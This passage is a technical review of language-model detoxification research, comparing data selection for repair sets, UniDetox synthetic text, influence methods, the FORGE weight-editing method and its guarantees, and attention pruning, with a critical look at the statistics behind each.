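| DAPT | 28.2 / 24.7 / 20.6 | 12.8 / 26.9 / 11.3 | 32.1 / 38.7 / 37.8 | 33.8 / 30.7 / 31.8 |
| DAPT with KL | 30.9 / 37.0 / 28.2 | 14.9 / 23.2 / 5.3 | 32.0 / 41.7 / 41.1 | 35.9 / 31.7 / 32.1 |
| DPO | 30.6 / 37.9 / 38.5 | 27.0 / 36.4 / 36.3 | 23.5 / 33.8 / 32.8 | 12.2 / 19.0 / 19.7 |
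| IRepair | 19.2 / 24.3 / 22.2 | 15.3 / 19.1 / 20.5 | 20.8 / 17.6 / 22.1 | 18.8 / 22.5 / 26.7 |
| IRepair with KL | 14.8 / 22.6 / 19.6 | 10.5 / 31.7 / 17.4 | 10.5 / 27.3 / 22.6 | 24.1 / 21.6 / 20.2 |

In 13 of the 20 cases, the full set removed more toxicity than the half chosen by SAPS. With DPO, the full set did better than every half on every model.

Which half of the data Li and Wang used made little difference to DPO. On Pythia, toxicity ended between 19.0 and 19.8 with all six subsets. They suggest that DPO learns mainly from the contrast within each pair, so the subject of the pair matters less. On GPT-2 XL, the choice may have made little difference simply because DPO on half the data barely changed the model, with LAMBADA perplexity going from 28.84 to between 28.90 and 29.65. Their explanation is more plausible on Pythia, where a random half cut toxicity by about half and raised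 WikiText-2 perplexity only from 12.21 to 12.71.

DAPT was much more sensitive to the choice of examples. On GPT-2 XL, toxicity fell to 10.8 with the half chosen by K-Center but only to 27.7 with the half chosen by CCS. On GPT-Neo, DAPT with KL made the model slightly more toxic than before with all six subsets.

Halving the data also reduced the damage to perplexity. DAPT raised GPT-2 XL's WikiText-2 perplexity from 18.53 to 27.26 with the full set, but only to 24.53 with SAPS and 25.02 with random sampling. The smaller increases may be due to less training rather than better examples. Repair times fell by roughly 40% to 50% in most cases, so the models trained on half the data probably received far fewer updates. Li and Wang did not test whether a model trained on the full set, but stopped after the same number of updates, would have similarly low perplexity.

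### Is SAPS better than random sampling?

Li and Wang conclude that SAPS gives the best balance between low toxicity, low perplexity and efficiency. Of the six ways of choosing half the data, SAPS left the least toxicity in 9 of the 20 cases. Random sampling and soft SAPS were best in three cases each, K-Center and CCS in two each, and GraNd in one.

SAPS left less toxicity than random sampling in 13 of 20 cases and more in the other 7. If the two methods were equally good, SAPS would win at least 13 of 20 comparisons about 13% of the time. Its average advantage was 3.1 points, but only 0.8 points when three repairs of GPT-2 XL are excluded. On Pythia, the largest model, random sampling did better with four of the five repair methods.

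The scores are also noisy. Li and Wang describe a test of only 50 challenge prompts, and the standard deviations between training runs are often 5 to 17 points. Their repair times are all multiples of 0.2 seconds, which suggests that each result is an average of five runs. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 10, two averages would need to differ by about 15 points to be statistically significant. Only two of the 20 differences between SAPS and random sampling are that large, and both come from GPT-2 XL.

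The soft SAPS results are another sign of noise. If soft SAPS draws the same share of examples from each cluster, as SAPS does, its subset should have nearly the same mix of texts as a random half, so soft SAPS and random sampling should give similar results. But they differed by an average of 3.9 points, more than the average advantage of SAPS over random sampling. With DAPT, soft SAPS did 11 points better than random sampling on GPT-2 XL and 7 points worse on Pythia.

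The best evidence for the boundary idea comes from comparing SAPS with soft SAPS, because they differ only in which examples they take from each cluster. With DAPT, with or without the KL penalty, SAPS left less toxicity than soft SAPS in all four models, by 2 to 11 points. With DPO and IRepair, SAPS did better in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

Li and Wang also varied the share of boundary samples on GPT-2 XL and Pythia. On GPT-2 XL, DAPT reduced toxicity to 21.78 with only central examples and to 11.27 with only boundary ones. Adding the KL penalty to DAPT changed these figures to 26.53 and 5.28. Toxicity after DPO varied by less than 4 points across the different shares. IRepair did best when a quarter of the examples were boundary samples, but with the KL penalty it did best when all of them were. On Pythia, most of these differences were much smaller.

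SAPS is therefore worth trying with DAPT on a model like GPT-2 XL, and it adds only seconds to the repair. For DPO or a larger model, these results give little reason to use anything more complex than random sampling.

### Subsets from 10% to 90%

Li and Wang also used SAPS to select subsets of 10% to 90% of the data for GPT-2 XL and Pythia. With DAPT and KL, GPT-2 XL's RPS fell from 132% with 50% of the data to 72% with 70% and 50% with 90%. They conclude that extra examples can be redundant or introduce noise, and recommend using 30% to 50% of the data for GPT-2 XL. With the same repair method, Pythia's RPS rose from 93% with 10% of the data to 250% with 90%, so they recommend 70% to 90% for that model.

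These curves look odd at the upper end. RPS is 100% with the full set by definition, so for GPT-2 XL it would have to double between 90% and 100% of the data. Adding the last tenth of the examples would have to cut toxicity from about 30 to 15, although these are the examples nearest the cluster centres, which SAPS treats as the least useful. For Pythia, adding the last tenth would raise toxicity from about 31 to 36.

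DPO on GPT-2 XL shows a similar jump. RPS was 14% with 10% of the data and stayed between 40% and 48% with 30% to 90% of it. Li and Wang take this as evidence that DPO needs little data. But if 90% of the data gives less than half the effect of the full set, either the last 10% is extremely valuable or something else differed between the runs. DPO on the full set also raised the model's LAMBADA perplexity to 44.78, with a standard deviation of 14.60, while the half-size sets left it near 29. The large standard deviation means that some full-set runs damaged the model far more than others.

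Random variation or different training settings for the full set could have caused all these jumps, so the test can't establish what share of the data is best for a given model. But very small sets did do badly in some cases. With a tenth of the data, IRepair with KL left GPT-2 XL slightly more toxic than before the repair.

### How much time selection saves

For GPT-2 Large with DAPT and KL, choosing half the data with SAPS and repairing the model took 1,086 seconds, compared with 2,154 for repair with the full set. Nearly all the saving came from the shorter training. Random sampling took 0.1 seconds to choose the data and K-Center took between 4 and 208, so they saved about as much time as SAPS in most cases.

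GraNd and CCS were much slower. Selection took between 76 and 2,570 seconds with GraNd. For IRepair on GPT-2 Large, selection with CCS took 13,226 seconds and training took another 2,481. Selecting and training on half the data with CCS therefore took more than three times as long as repairing the model with the full set, which took 4,485 seconds.

A developer who plans many repairs could reuse one selection, so a slow selection rule would add less time per repair. SAPS, K-Center and random sampling can select examples without the model being repaired, so a developer could use the same subset for several models. GraNd's gradient norms depend on the model, so a developer might have to recalculate them for each one.

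### IRepair did less well in the rerun

The full-set repairs were also a rerun of the IRepair study, with repeated training runs instead of a single random seed. In the next table, the toxicity that Imtiaz and colleagues first reported is before the slash, and Li and Wang's result is after it.

| Repair method, full set | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 12.0 / 28.2 | 39.7 / 12.8 | 31.6 / 32.1 |
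| DAPT with KL | 13.9 / 30.9 | 5.2 / 14.9 | 37.9 / 32.0 |
| DPO | 15.0 / 30.6 | 22.7 / 27.0 | 12.3 / 23.5 |
| IRepair | 7.7 / 19.2 | 10.7 / 15.3 | 5.7 / 20.8 |
| IRepair with KL | 5.1 / 14.8 | 4.7 / 10.5 | 4.9 / 10.5 |

Toxicity was higher in the rerun in 13 of the 15 cases. Toxicity after IRepair with KL averaged 11.9 instead of 4.9 over the three models.

Chance may explain part of the difference. On GPT-2 Large, the original IRepair result is about 1.5 standard deviations below the new average, which isn't unusual for a single run. The original DPO result is about three standard deviations below, which is much less likely. The largest change was in the other direction, for DAPT on GPT-2 XL. Its toxicity was 39.7 in the original study but averaged 12.8 in the rerun, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the original run had probably failed.

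Different prompts are another possible cause. Li and Wang may have tested on the 50 prompts that Imtiaz and colleagues used only for tuning. Li and Wang also seem to have measured perplexity on different text. The unrepaired GPT-2 Large has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 20.93 in their study and 19.44 in the original study, although the same model should get the same score on the same text.

But a smaller test set doesn't easily explain why the repairs did worse, because settings tuned on those 50 prompts should do well on them. The prompts also weren't more likely to draw toxic text from the unrepaired GPT-2 Large, which scored 41.9 in one study and 41.5 in the other.

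The training itself probably differed too. On GPT-2 Large, DPO raised the sum of the two perplexities by 26% in the original study but by only 4% in the rerun. The rerun therefore seems to have been a much gentler repair, which would leave more toxicity. IRepair raised the sum by 7% in the original and by 21% in the rerun, yet the rerun removed less toxicity, so a gentler repair can't explain IRepair's weaker result. The cause of the difference remains unconfirmed, but Li and Wang have published their code, which may help other researchers find it.

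IRepair with KL still left the least toxicity on all three of the original models, but it came third on Pythia. DPO reduced Pythia's toxicity to 12.2, compared with 18.8 for IRepair and 24.1 for IRepair with KL. The two perplexities added up to 41.0 after DPO and 39.8 after IRepair with KL, so DPO removed far more toxicity with only slightly higher total perplexity. Pythia differs from the original models in family and training data as well as size, so this one result can't show whether IRepair's advantage disappears with size.

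### Generating a repair set for several models

Selection can only work with the examples a developer already has. *UniDetox*, whose synthetic text detoxified several unrelated models in the 2025 tests, describes a way to generate a repair set instead. It takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech to make it more toxic.
2. Generate text that the original model finds more probable than the toxic copy does.
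3. Train the model that needs repair on this text with the ordinary loss.

The second step is called contrastive decoding. For each possible next token, it subtracts one log-probability from the other:

score(token) = log p(token, original model) − log p(token, toxic copy)

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which makes each token's new probability proportional to its probability under the model divided by its probability under the toxic copy. In the earlier example, the model continues "He is a complete" with "stranger" (probability 0.5), "gentleman" (0.25) or "idiot" (0.25). If the toxic copy gives the same words 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the ratios are 1.67, 2.5 and 0.42. The new probabilities are about 36% for "stranger", 55% for "gentleman" and 9% for "idiot".

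Choosing words by the ratio alone can produce nonsense. A word with a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.000001 in the toxic copy has a ratio of 100, so the method would nearly always choose it. *UniDetox* therefore excludes every token whose probability in the original model is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. In this example, a fraction of 0.1 would exclude any word with a probability below 0.05.

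There is also a mathematical reason to expect such text to work as a repair set. Let θ be the original weights and τ the change in the weights that made the copy toxic. If that change is small, the score of a whole text x is approximately

score(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ log p(x)

The last term is the direction in which training on x moves the weights, so a high score means that training on x pushes the weights away from the toxic copy. An earlier method, task arithmetic, does this directly by subtracting a multiple of τ from the weights. But τ has one number for each weight in GPT-2 XL, so a developer can't subtract it from a model with a different architecture, though they can train that model on the same text.

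The argument applies only to GPT-2 XL, because another model's gradients may point in different directions, but experiments showed that the text also works on OPT, Falcon and Llama 2. The toxic copy had learned from 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. To check whether the repair extended beyond these subjects, the researchers also used test prompts about physical and mental disabilities.

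They compared the method with safety instructions in the prompt, task arithmetic, two methods that steer the output, and undistilled text from GPT-2 XL, but not with DPO or IRepair. Their tests also used different prompts and a different classifier from Li and Wang's, so the results don't show whether synthetic text works better than a selected half of Lee and colleagues' pairs.

A synthetic set would be most useful to a developer who maintains several models, because making the set requires only one toxic copy, while task arithmetic requires a new toxic copy for each architecture.

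### Finding the tokens that cause toxicity

GraNd measures only the size of an example's gradient. Influence methods also use the gradient's direction, so they can estimate whether training on the example makes toxic text more or less probable.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example and t the gradient of the loss on a toxic text. One training step on the example, with learning rate η, changes the toxic text's loss by about

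−η · (g · t)

If g · t is positive, training on the example lowers the loss on the toxic text, making that text more probable. Suppose a model has just two weights and t is (0, 1). GraNd would rank an example with a gradient of (3, 0) above one with a gradient of (0, 1), because its norm is three times as large. But training on the first example wouldn't change the loss on the toxic text, while training on the second would make that text more probable.

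This calculation covers a single step. A full influence function estimates an example's effect on the finished model by adding the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

influence = −tᵀ H⁻¹ g

For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

*IF-Guide* (2025) uses influence to find individual toxic tokens in training data. This is more precise than accepting or rejecting whole documents, because a mostly harmless page can contain one abusive sentence.

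A developer could use the same principle to choose clean examples for a repair set. The most useful ones would have a negative g · t, because training on them makes toxic text less probable. Li and Wang did not test an influence method, and its computing time might be a problem because it would need a gradient for every candidate example. GraNd also needs these gradients, and its selection step sometimes took nearly as long as the repair.

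## 2026: Repairing one output at a time with a check after each edit

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repairs one output at a time. The method finds the word that made a text toxic, edits the weights so that the model prefers another word, and has the model write the text again. If the new text scores clearly worse, the method undoes the edit. Most other repairs train a model on the whole repair set and measure toxicity only afterwards, so a developer can't trace a change in the weights back to a particular toxic text.

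They tested it on GPT-2 and on versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The prompts came from the gender and sex section of HolisticBias, a large collection of prompts that mention social groups.

### Finding the word to replace

FORGE works through each prompt as follows:

1. The model continues the prompt by always choosing the most probable next token, which researchers call greedy decoding.
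2. A toxicity classifier scores the first token of the continuation, then the first two, and so on, until one of these openings scores above 0.1.
3. FORGE removes each of the last five tokens of that opening in turn and scores the rest. The token whose removal lowers the score most is the one to replace.
4. It tries the model's 30 highest-ranked tokens in that position, has the model continue from each, and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones by their scores.
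5. An editor changes the weights so that the highest-ranked acceptable token overtakes the highest-ranked toxic ones.
6. The model writes the whole continuation again. FORGE keeps the edit if the toxicity score has risen by no more than 0.02. Otherwise it restores the old weights and tries again with new candidates.

FORGE then looks for the next toxic position in the same text. It stops when no opening scores above 0.1, or when it reaches a limit, such as 15 repairs or 300 seconds per prompt.

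Suppose a model continues a prompt with "is a complete idiot". The openings "is", "is a" and "is a complete" all score below 0.1 for toxicity, but the full phrase scores 0.95. Removing "complete" lowers the score by 0.02 and removing "idiot" lowers it by 0.93, so FORGE replaces "idiot". Among the alternatives, "moron" is toxic, while "stranger" and "mystery" are acceptable. If the model ranks "stranger" above "mystery", the editor has to put "stranger" ahead of "idiot" and "moron".

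Hsu and colleagues consider the sorting in step 4 their main contribution. Methods for correcting facts need a right answer to replace the wrong one, and a toxic sentence doesn't come with one. Once FORGE has chosen an acceptable token, different editors can make the edit. Hsu and colleagues tried two, one for the output matrix and one for the feed-forward layers.

### Editing the output matrix

The output matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. To get a token's raw score, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden state h, the activations after the last layer, and adds up the products. Suppose h is (1, 2), the safe token's row is (0.5, 0.3) and the toxic token's row is (0.4, 0.8). The safe token scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and the toxic one scores 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0, so the safe token is 0.9 behind.

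FORGE requires the safe token to lead by 0.1, so the gap must change by 1.0. The smallest such change, measured by the sum of squares, adds (0.1, 0.2) to the safe row and subtracts it from the toxic row. Each row's change shifts its token's score by 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, so the safe token now scores 1.6 and the toxic one 1.5.

The same edit also affects other texts. Where the hidden state is (2, −1), neither score changes, but where it is (2, 1), the gap between the two tokens shifts by 0.8. The editor therefore adds conditions for positions it must protect. In simplified form, it solves

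minimise ‖ΔW‖² subject to
(safe row − toxic row) · h ≥ 0.1 for each toxic candidate
(top row − rival row) · h′ ≥ 0.1 for each protected position

Here ΔW is the change to the output matrix, the rows are those of the edited matrix, and h′ is the hidden state at a protected position. This is a quadratic program because it minimises a sum of squares under linear conditions. The protected positions come from earlier repairs and from the model's continuations of 50 neutral prompts on topics such as weather and science.

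A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers in each hidden state has an output matrix with 38 million entries. To keep the problem small, the editor allows only changes of the form ΔW = UA. U contains the matrix's four strongest directions, found by singular value decomposition, which leaves 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers to choose in A. The editor must therefore change many rows together instead of just the two changed in the example. Hsu and colleagues expect this to protect rare tokens from large isolated changes.

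FORGE adapts this editor from *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same group's earlier work on text classifiers. WARP edits a layer followed by a curved activation function, so its linear conditions are only approximate. FORGE edits the output matrix, which produces the raw scores directly, so its conditions are exact as long as the hidden state stays fixed.

### Editing feed-forward layers with a projection

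The other editor changes the second matrix in several feed-forward layers. Adding Δ to one of these matrices changes its output for an input x by Δx. If Δx is zero for every input that ordinary text produces, the edit would not change the model's output on that text.

*AlphaEdit* (2024), a method for correcting facts, uses a projection to limit an edit's effect on other text. As Suresh and Hariharan (2026) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, the developer collects inputs K₀ from text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, finds the directions these inputs hardly use (their null space), and builds a matrix P that keeps only those directions. Since PK₀ is approximately zero, an edit of the form ΔP has almost no effect on the collected inputs.

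For example, suppose all the neutral inputs lie along (1, 0). P then discards the first number of any input and keeps the second. An edit can't affect a neutral input of (5, 0), but it can still act on a toxic context with an input of (3, 1). The protection depends on the sample of neutral text, because an edit can also affect an ordinary sentence whose input lies partly along directions missing from that sample.

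FORGE's null-space editor pushes the layers' output towards the acceptable token and spreads the change over several middle and later layers. After each repair, it adds the repaired input to the inputs it must protect. It doesn't guarantee that the acceptable token will lead by any particular margin.

### Results on five models

Hsu and colleagues measured average toxicity, perplexity on WikiText-2, and a bias score for differences between groups:

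bias = Σ |T̄ − T(group)|

T(group) is the average toxicity of the continuations for one group, and T̄ is the average over the groups. If three groups have toxicities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is 0.2 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. If all three had a toxicity of 0.4, the bias would be zero. Low toxicity therefore doesn't necessarily mean low bias, as *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) points out. But halving every group's toxicity also halves the bias, so a general detoxification lowers both.

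They compared FORGE with LoRA on the output matrix and with full fine-tuning. All the methods used the same few dozen repair prompts, and the test used 1,886 other prompts from the same section of HolisticBias. Each cell gives the percentage fall in bias, fall in toxicity and rise in perplexity, in that order. A minus sign means bias rose.

| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | FORGE, output matrix | FORGE, null space |
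|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 77 / 68 / 27 | 92 / 80 / 407 | 72 / 71 / 7 | 94 / 91 / 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 58 / 47 / 108 | 84 / 70 / 8,188 | 79 / 76 / 7 | 78 / 72 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57 / 59 / 21 | 88 / 64 / 3,110 | 88 / 90 / 6 | 78 / 71 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −7 / 32 / 69 | 94 / 97 / 7,438 | 80 / 87 / 20 | 99.5 / 88 / 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21 / 19 / 188 | 97 / 92 / 29,620 | 70 / 76 / 12 | 99 / 94 / 11 |

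Both editors cut toxicity by 70.5% to 93.7%, and perplexity rose by at most 20.4%. LoRA removed less toxicity than either editor on every model and raised perplexity more. The editors' reductions are large for a small repair set. A single refusal was enough in other work, but only for models that had already learned to refuse.

The lowest bias score was 0.0019, for Llama 3.2 1B after null-space editing. The model's average toxicity was 0.0143, and the groups' scores were almost identical. The repair may have made the model treat the groups equally, or the model may now write much the same thing whatever the prompt. Perplexity on Wikipedia text can't show which explanation is right, and Hsu and colleagues report neither human ratings nor a measure of how varied or relevant the continuations were.

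### Why each editor suits different models

The null-space editor removed more bias from GPT-2 and the Llama models, while the output-matrix editor did better on the Qwen models. To find out why, Hsu and colleagues switched off individual feed-forward layers and measured how far toxicity fell. In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest effect came 67% of the way through the network, at the end of the range that the null-space editor works on (28% to 67%). In Qwen 2.5 3B, it came at 91% to 97%, close to the output matrix.

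This fits the idea that an editor works best near the layers that produce the toxic text. But the reported measurement covers only two models, and on Qwen 2.5 1.5B the editors' bias reductions differed by only 1.5 percentage points. A stronger test would apply the null-space editor to the last layers of Qwen 2.5 3B to see whether it catches up.

Hsu and colleagues also measured how much each editor changed the weights. The output-matrix editor changed its matrix by 2% to 9%, relative to its original size, and the null-space editor changed its layers by 7% to 10%. Yet the output-matrix editor raised perplexity more on every model. A change to the output matrix directly affects every word the model writes, so a small change there can do more harm than a larger one elsewhere.

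### Why fine-tuning collapsed

Full fine-tuning lowered toxicity largely by destroying the models' ability to predict text. In Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 13.9 to about 4,100. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples to guide an update of the whole model.

The loss they chose is probably another cause. They used unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each token in a toxic continuation:

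loss = −Σ log(1 − p(token))

This loss pushes down a token's raw score in proportion to its probability p, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the push of one with a probability of 0.1. It therefore pushes hardest on the most predictable tokens in a toxic sentence, which are usually harmless words such as "of" and "the". Ordinary training on neutral prompts was supposed to limit the damage, but it evidently wasn't enough.

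Earlier results also suggest that the training loss matters. When Klein and Nabi trained Mistral only to avoid toxic paraphrases, it wrote strings of single characters. Solaiman and Dennison trained GPT-3 to imitate 80 written answers, which barely affected its general ability. FORGE's output could be used for a fairer comparison, because each successful repair leaves a toxic continuation and a cleaner one for the same prompt. Hsu and colleagues did not train a model with DPO on such pairs.

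They did test whether stopping earlier would prevent the collapse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 again and stopped once perplexity on held-out text passed a limit:

| Limit on perplexity | Epoch at which training stopped | Fall in bias | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 92.3% | 407.2% |
| 1.2 times the original | 1 | 82.6% | 22.9% |
| 1.5 times | 2 | 79.0% | 51.8% |
| 2 times | 4 | 89.3% | 136.3% |
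| 3 times | 6 | 88.2% | 224.7% |

Stopping early avoided most of the damage. At the tightest limit, fine-tuning removed more bias than the output-matrix editor (82.6% compared with 72.3%), but raised perplexity about three times as much. The null-space editor still did better than fine-tuning on both measures.

Training stopped at the first epoch under the tightest limit, so a lower learning rate might have given a better balance. The rate for GPT-2 was 0.00005, 50 times the rate Imtiaz and colleagues used for DPO. Hsu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the other four models, where the collapse was much worse.

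### From 42 prompts down to one

FORGE is meant for a developer who has just discovered a fault and has only a few examples of it. To simulate this, Hsu and colleagues shrank GPT-2's repair set from 42 prompts to one and measured bias at each size. They report the results only in a chart. With the output-matrix editor, bias fell in steps as the set grew and never rose. The null-space editor gave one poor result with very few prompts, after which bias settled at a low value. With LoRA or full fine-tuning, bias rose and fell as they added prompts, and LoRA's results had not settled even with all 42.

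FORGE is stable partly because it edits the weights only when a prompt leads to toxic text, and only 9 of the 42 prompts needed an edit. If the order of the prompts stays the same, adding one of the other 33 can't change the result. Fine-tuning, in contrast, starts again from the original weights for each set. Repeating the test with the prompts in different orders would show how much FORGE's result depends on which faults it repairs first.

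The nine repairs required solving the quadratic program 17 times, an average of 1.89 times per repair. FORGE kept 16 of the 17 resulting edits and undid one, and all nine repairs ended with no opening above the toxicity threshold. The 16 edits, based on nine texts, lowered average toxicity by 71% on 1,886 other prompts.

The appendix gives a different count, with 36 to 40 prompts per model used in the repair. The two counts may be compatible, because FORGE skips a prompt only if its toxicity is below 0.05 but makes an edit only if it is above 0.1, and an early edit may also fix later prompts.

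Solving the quadratic program is only part of the computation. For each position, FORGE also has the model continue from 30 candidate tokens, so 17 attempts would require generating about 500 short texts and scoring each with a classifier. Hsu and colleagues don't report running times, but their limit of 300 seconds per prompt means the nine repairs took at most 45 minutes on one GPU.

### Removing attention heads instead

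Hsu and colleagues also compared FORGE with Attention Pruning, a method that removes some of a model's attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side to bring in information from earlier in the text. Dasu and colleagues, who developed the method, look for a set of heads whose removal lowers bias without raising perplexity much.

They can't test every set, because a model with 1,000 heads has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. They also can't test heads one at a time and add up the effects, because removing two heads together may do harm that removing either one alone does not. Instead, they use simulated annealing. The search starts from a random set, adds or removes one head at a time, and compares the sets by a cost:

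cost = ε · bias + (1 − ε) · perplexity

The search usually keeps changes that improve the score, but sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. Scoring one set takes several minutes in a large model, so Dasu and colleagues train small neural networks to predict the bias and perplexity, and run the search on those predictions.

These are the results on GPT-2:

| Method | Fall in bias | Fall in toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
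|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Pruning | 73.9% | 66.0% | 19.2% |
| FORGE, output matrix | 72.3% | 70.9% | 7.4% |
| FORGE, null space | 94.1% | 91.4% | 3.1% |

Pruning removed slightly more bias than the output-matrix editor, but raised perplexity more than twice as much. The null-space editor did better on all three measures. This comparison covers only one model. Dasu and colleagues also found that pruning for gender bias reduced bias related to race, nationality, sexual orientation or age by up to 65%. Hsu and colleagues tested FORGE only on prompts about gender and sex.

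### What the guarantees cover

Hsu and colleagues prove three guarantees, which they call certificates. One, which applies to both editors, is that no edit FORGE keeps can raise the toxicity score of the repaired text by more than 0.02. This follows from the check in step 6. The limit applies to each edit separately, and FORGE can make up to 15 edits per prompt, so a text that started with a score of 0.12 could in principle end at 0.42 without breaking the guarantee. No such rise occurred in the nine GPT-2 repairs.

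The other two certificates apply only to the output-matrix editor. One guarantees that, at a repaired position, the acceptable token leads each toxic token on the editor's list by at least 0.1. The other guarantees that, at a protected position, the original top token keeps its lead over the rivals on the list. Neither covers tokens that aren't on the list, and one of those could score higher than all of them because the edit changes many rows of the matrix at once. Regenerating the text would catch this at the repaired position.

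A lead of 0.1 also offers little protection when the model samples its words, as it usually does in chat services. It makes the acceptable token only e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as probable as the toxic one. In the worked example, if the model had only those two tokens to choose from, the edit would stop greedy decoding from choosing the toxic token, but sampling would still choose it 48% of the time, down from 71%. The standard RealToxicityPrompts test, which samples 25 continuations per prompt, would therefore be a much harder test of the repair.

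None of the certificates covers new prompts, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that the repair carries over to them comes from the 1,886 test prompts. In the WARP experiments, the method corrected every example in its repair sets and kept the right answer on every protected example, but the classifiers' accuracy on other ordinary inputs fell from 98–99% to 84–93%. Without any protected examples, it fell almost to zero.

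### Shared input and output matrices

The two output-matrix certificates also assume that the hidden state stays fixed during the edit. This holds if the edit changes only the output matrix. But many small models use weight tying, where the same matrix turns each input token into a list of numbers and scores the possible next tokens. In a tied model, editing the output matrix also changes the numbers that represent the input, which changes the hidden state.

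Each of the five models normally uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) lists GPT-2 among the models that do this. Tying is the default for the two Llama models in PyTorch's *llama3_2_1b* and *llama3_2_3b*. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both Qwen models as tied.

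Hsu and colleagues don't say whether they separated the matrices before editing. If they did, the proof holds, but the repaired model has to store a second matrix, which adds 38 million numbers for the 50,000-token model in the earlier example.

If they did not, the certificates may fail. In the worked example, the edit put the safe token ahead by 0.1 for a hidden state of (1, 2). If the edit also moved the hidden state to (0.6, 2.0), the safe token would score 1.36 and the toxic one 1.38, so the toxic token would be ahead again. FORGE would still detect this in the repaired text, because it regenerates that text with the edited weights. It has no such check for the protected positions, but a developer can test them by recalculating all the margins after the final edit.

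The measured falls in toxicity don't depend on the answer, and neither does the null-space editor, which never claims a fixed hidden state.

### The classifier's part in the repair

FORGE uses one toxicity score to find the faulty word, rank the alternatives, decide whether to accept the edit and measure the final result. Hsu and colleagues say the score comes from the "unbiased" version of the Detoxify classifier. The classifier's errors can therefore affect both the repair and the measurement of its success. Meng and colleagues' repair of Llama had a similar weakness, but FORGE is more exposed to these errors because it searches for the exact word that raises the score.

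This matters especially for prompts about gender and sex. Perspective often gave high scores to harmless text containing the word "gay". If Detoxify makes the same mistake, removing that word will lower the score most, and FORGE will teach the model to avoid it. The repaired model would then score as less toxic and less biased, even though it had only stopped mentioning gay people. The threshold of 0.1 makes such mistakes more likely than a higher threshold would.

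FORGE records which prompt, position and token led to each edit. It made only 16 edits to GPT-2, so a person could read the whole list in a few minutes and reject any that target an identity word. Scoring the test continuations with an unrelated classifier would be a further check.

### Independent evidence on the null-space editor

Nobody seems to have independently rerun FORGE yet, but Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit, the source of its null-space editor. After making 2,000 factual corrections, they measured how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one. The rate was 92% for Llama 3.2 1B, 97% for Llama 3.2 3B and nearly 100% for Qwen 2.5 3B, but only 49% for Phi-3 and 45% for Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in how Phi-3 and Gemma 2 arrange or rescale their feed-forward layers violate the method's assumptions. Hsu and colleagues tested FORGE on GPT-2,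 Llama and Qwen models, so their good results may not carry over to Phi or Gemma.

The projection did not fully protect related facts either. In Llama 3.2 3B, the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 87% to 66%. Between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to about half in all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested that far, but later recovered in two. FORGE's repairs involve far fewer edits, so this limit matters mainly to developers who keep repairing the same model for years.

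The edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when their preferences between answers looked right. Suresh and Hariharan fixed a fault in the text-generation code, which helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. They couldn't tell whether the remaining problem came from the software or the edits. FORGE checks each repaired text only for toxicity, so incoherent text can pass.

### Other weight edits from 2026

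*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) describes an edit that needs no training. For each selected layer, the method averages the activations on toxic texts and on non-toxic texts, and calculates the difference between the two averages, δ. It then subtracts from the weight matrix another matrix built from δ and the toxic average k. If that second matrix is a multiple of δkᵀ, the edit doesn't change the output for inputs at right angles to k, but removes some of the output along δ for inputs similar to k. Unlike FORGE, this edit uses averages over many texts rather than targeting one word.

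*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) describes GLOSS, which, like ProFS, removes toxic directions from the feed-forward weights. GLOSS collects candidate directions from every layer, keeps those that promote toxic words, and combines them into a single subspace for the whole model. Checking which words each direction promotes addresses a weakness of ProFS, which doesn't separate toxic differences from harmless ones.

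REPO, the method in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), trains on token-level preferences and applies them to the model's internal activations instead of its output. It changes the weights more than the methods it was compared with, but its effect on the model's predictions is more closely confined to toxic words. Similarly, of FORGE's two editors, the one that changed the weights more did less harm to perplexity. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the repaired model writes.
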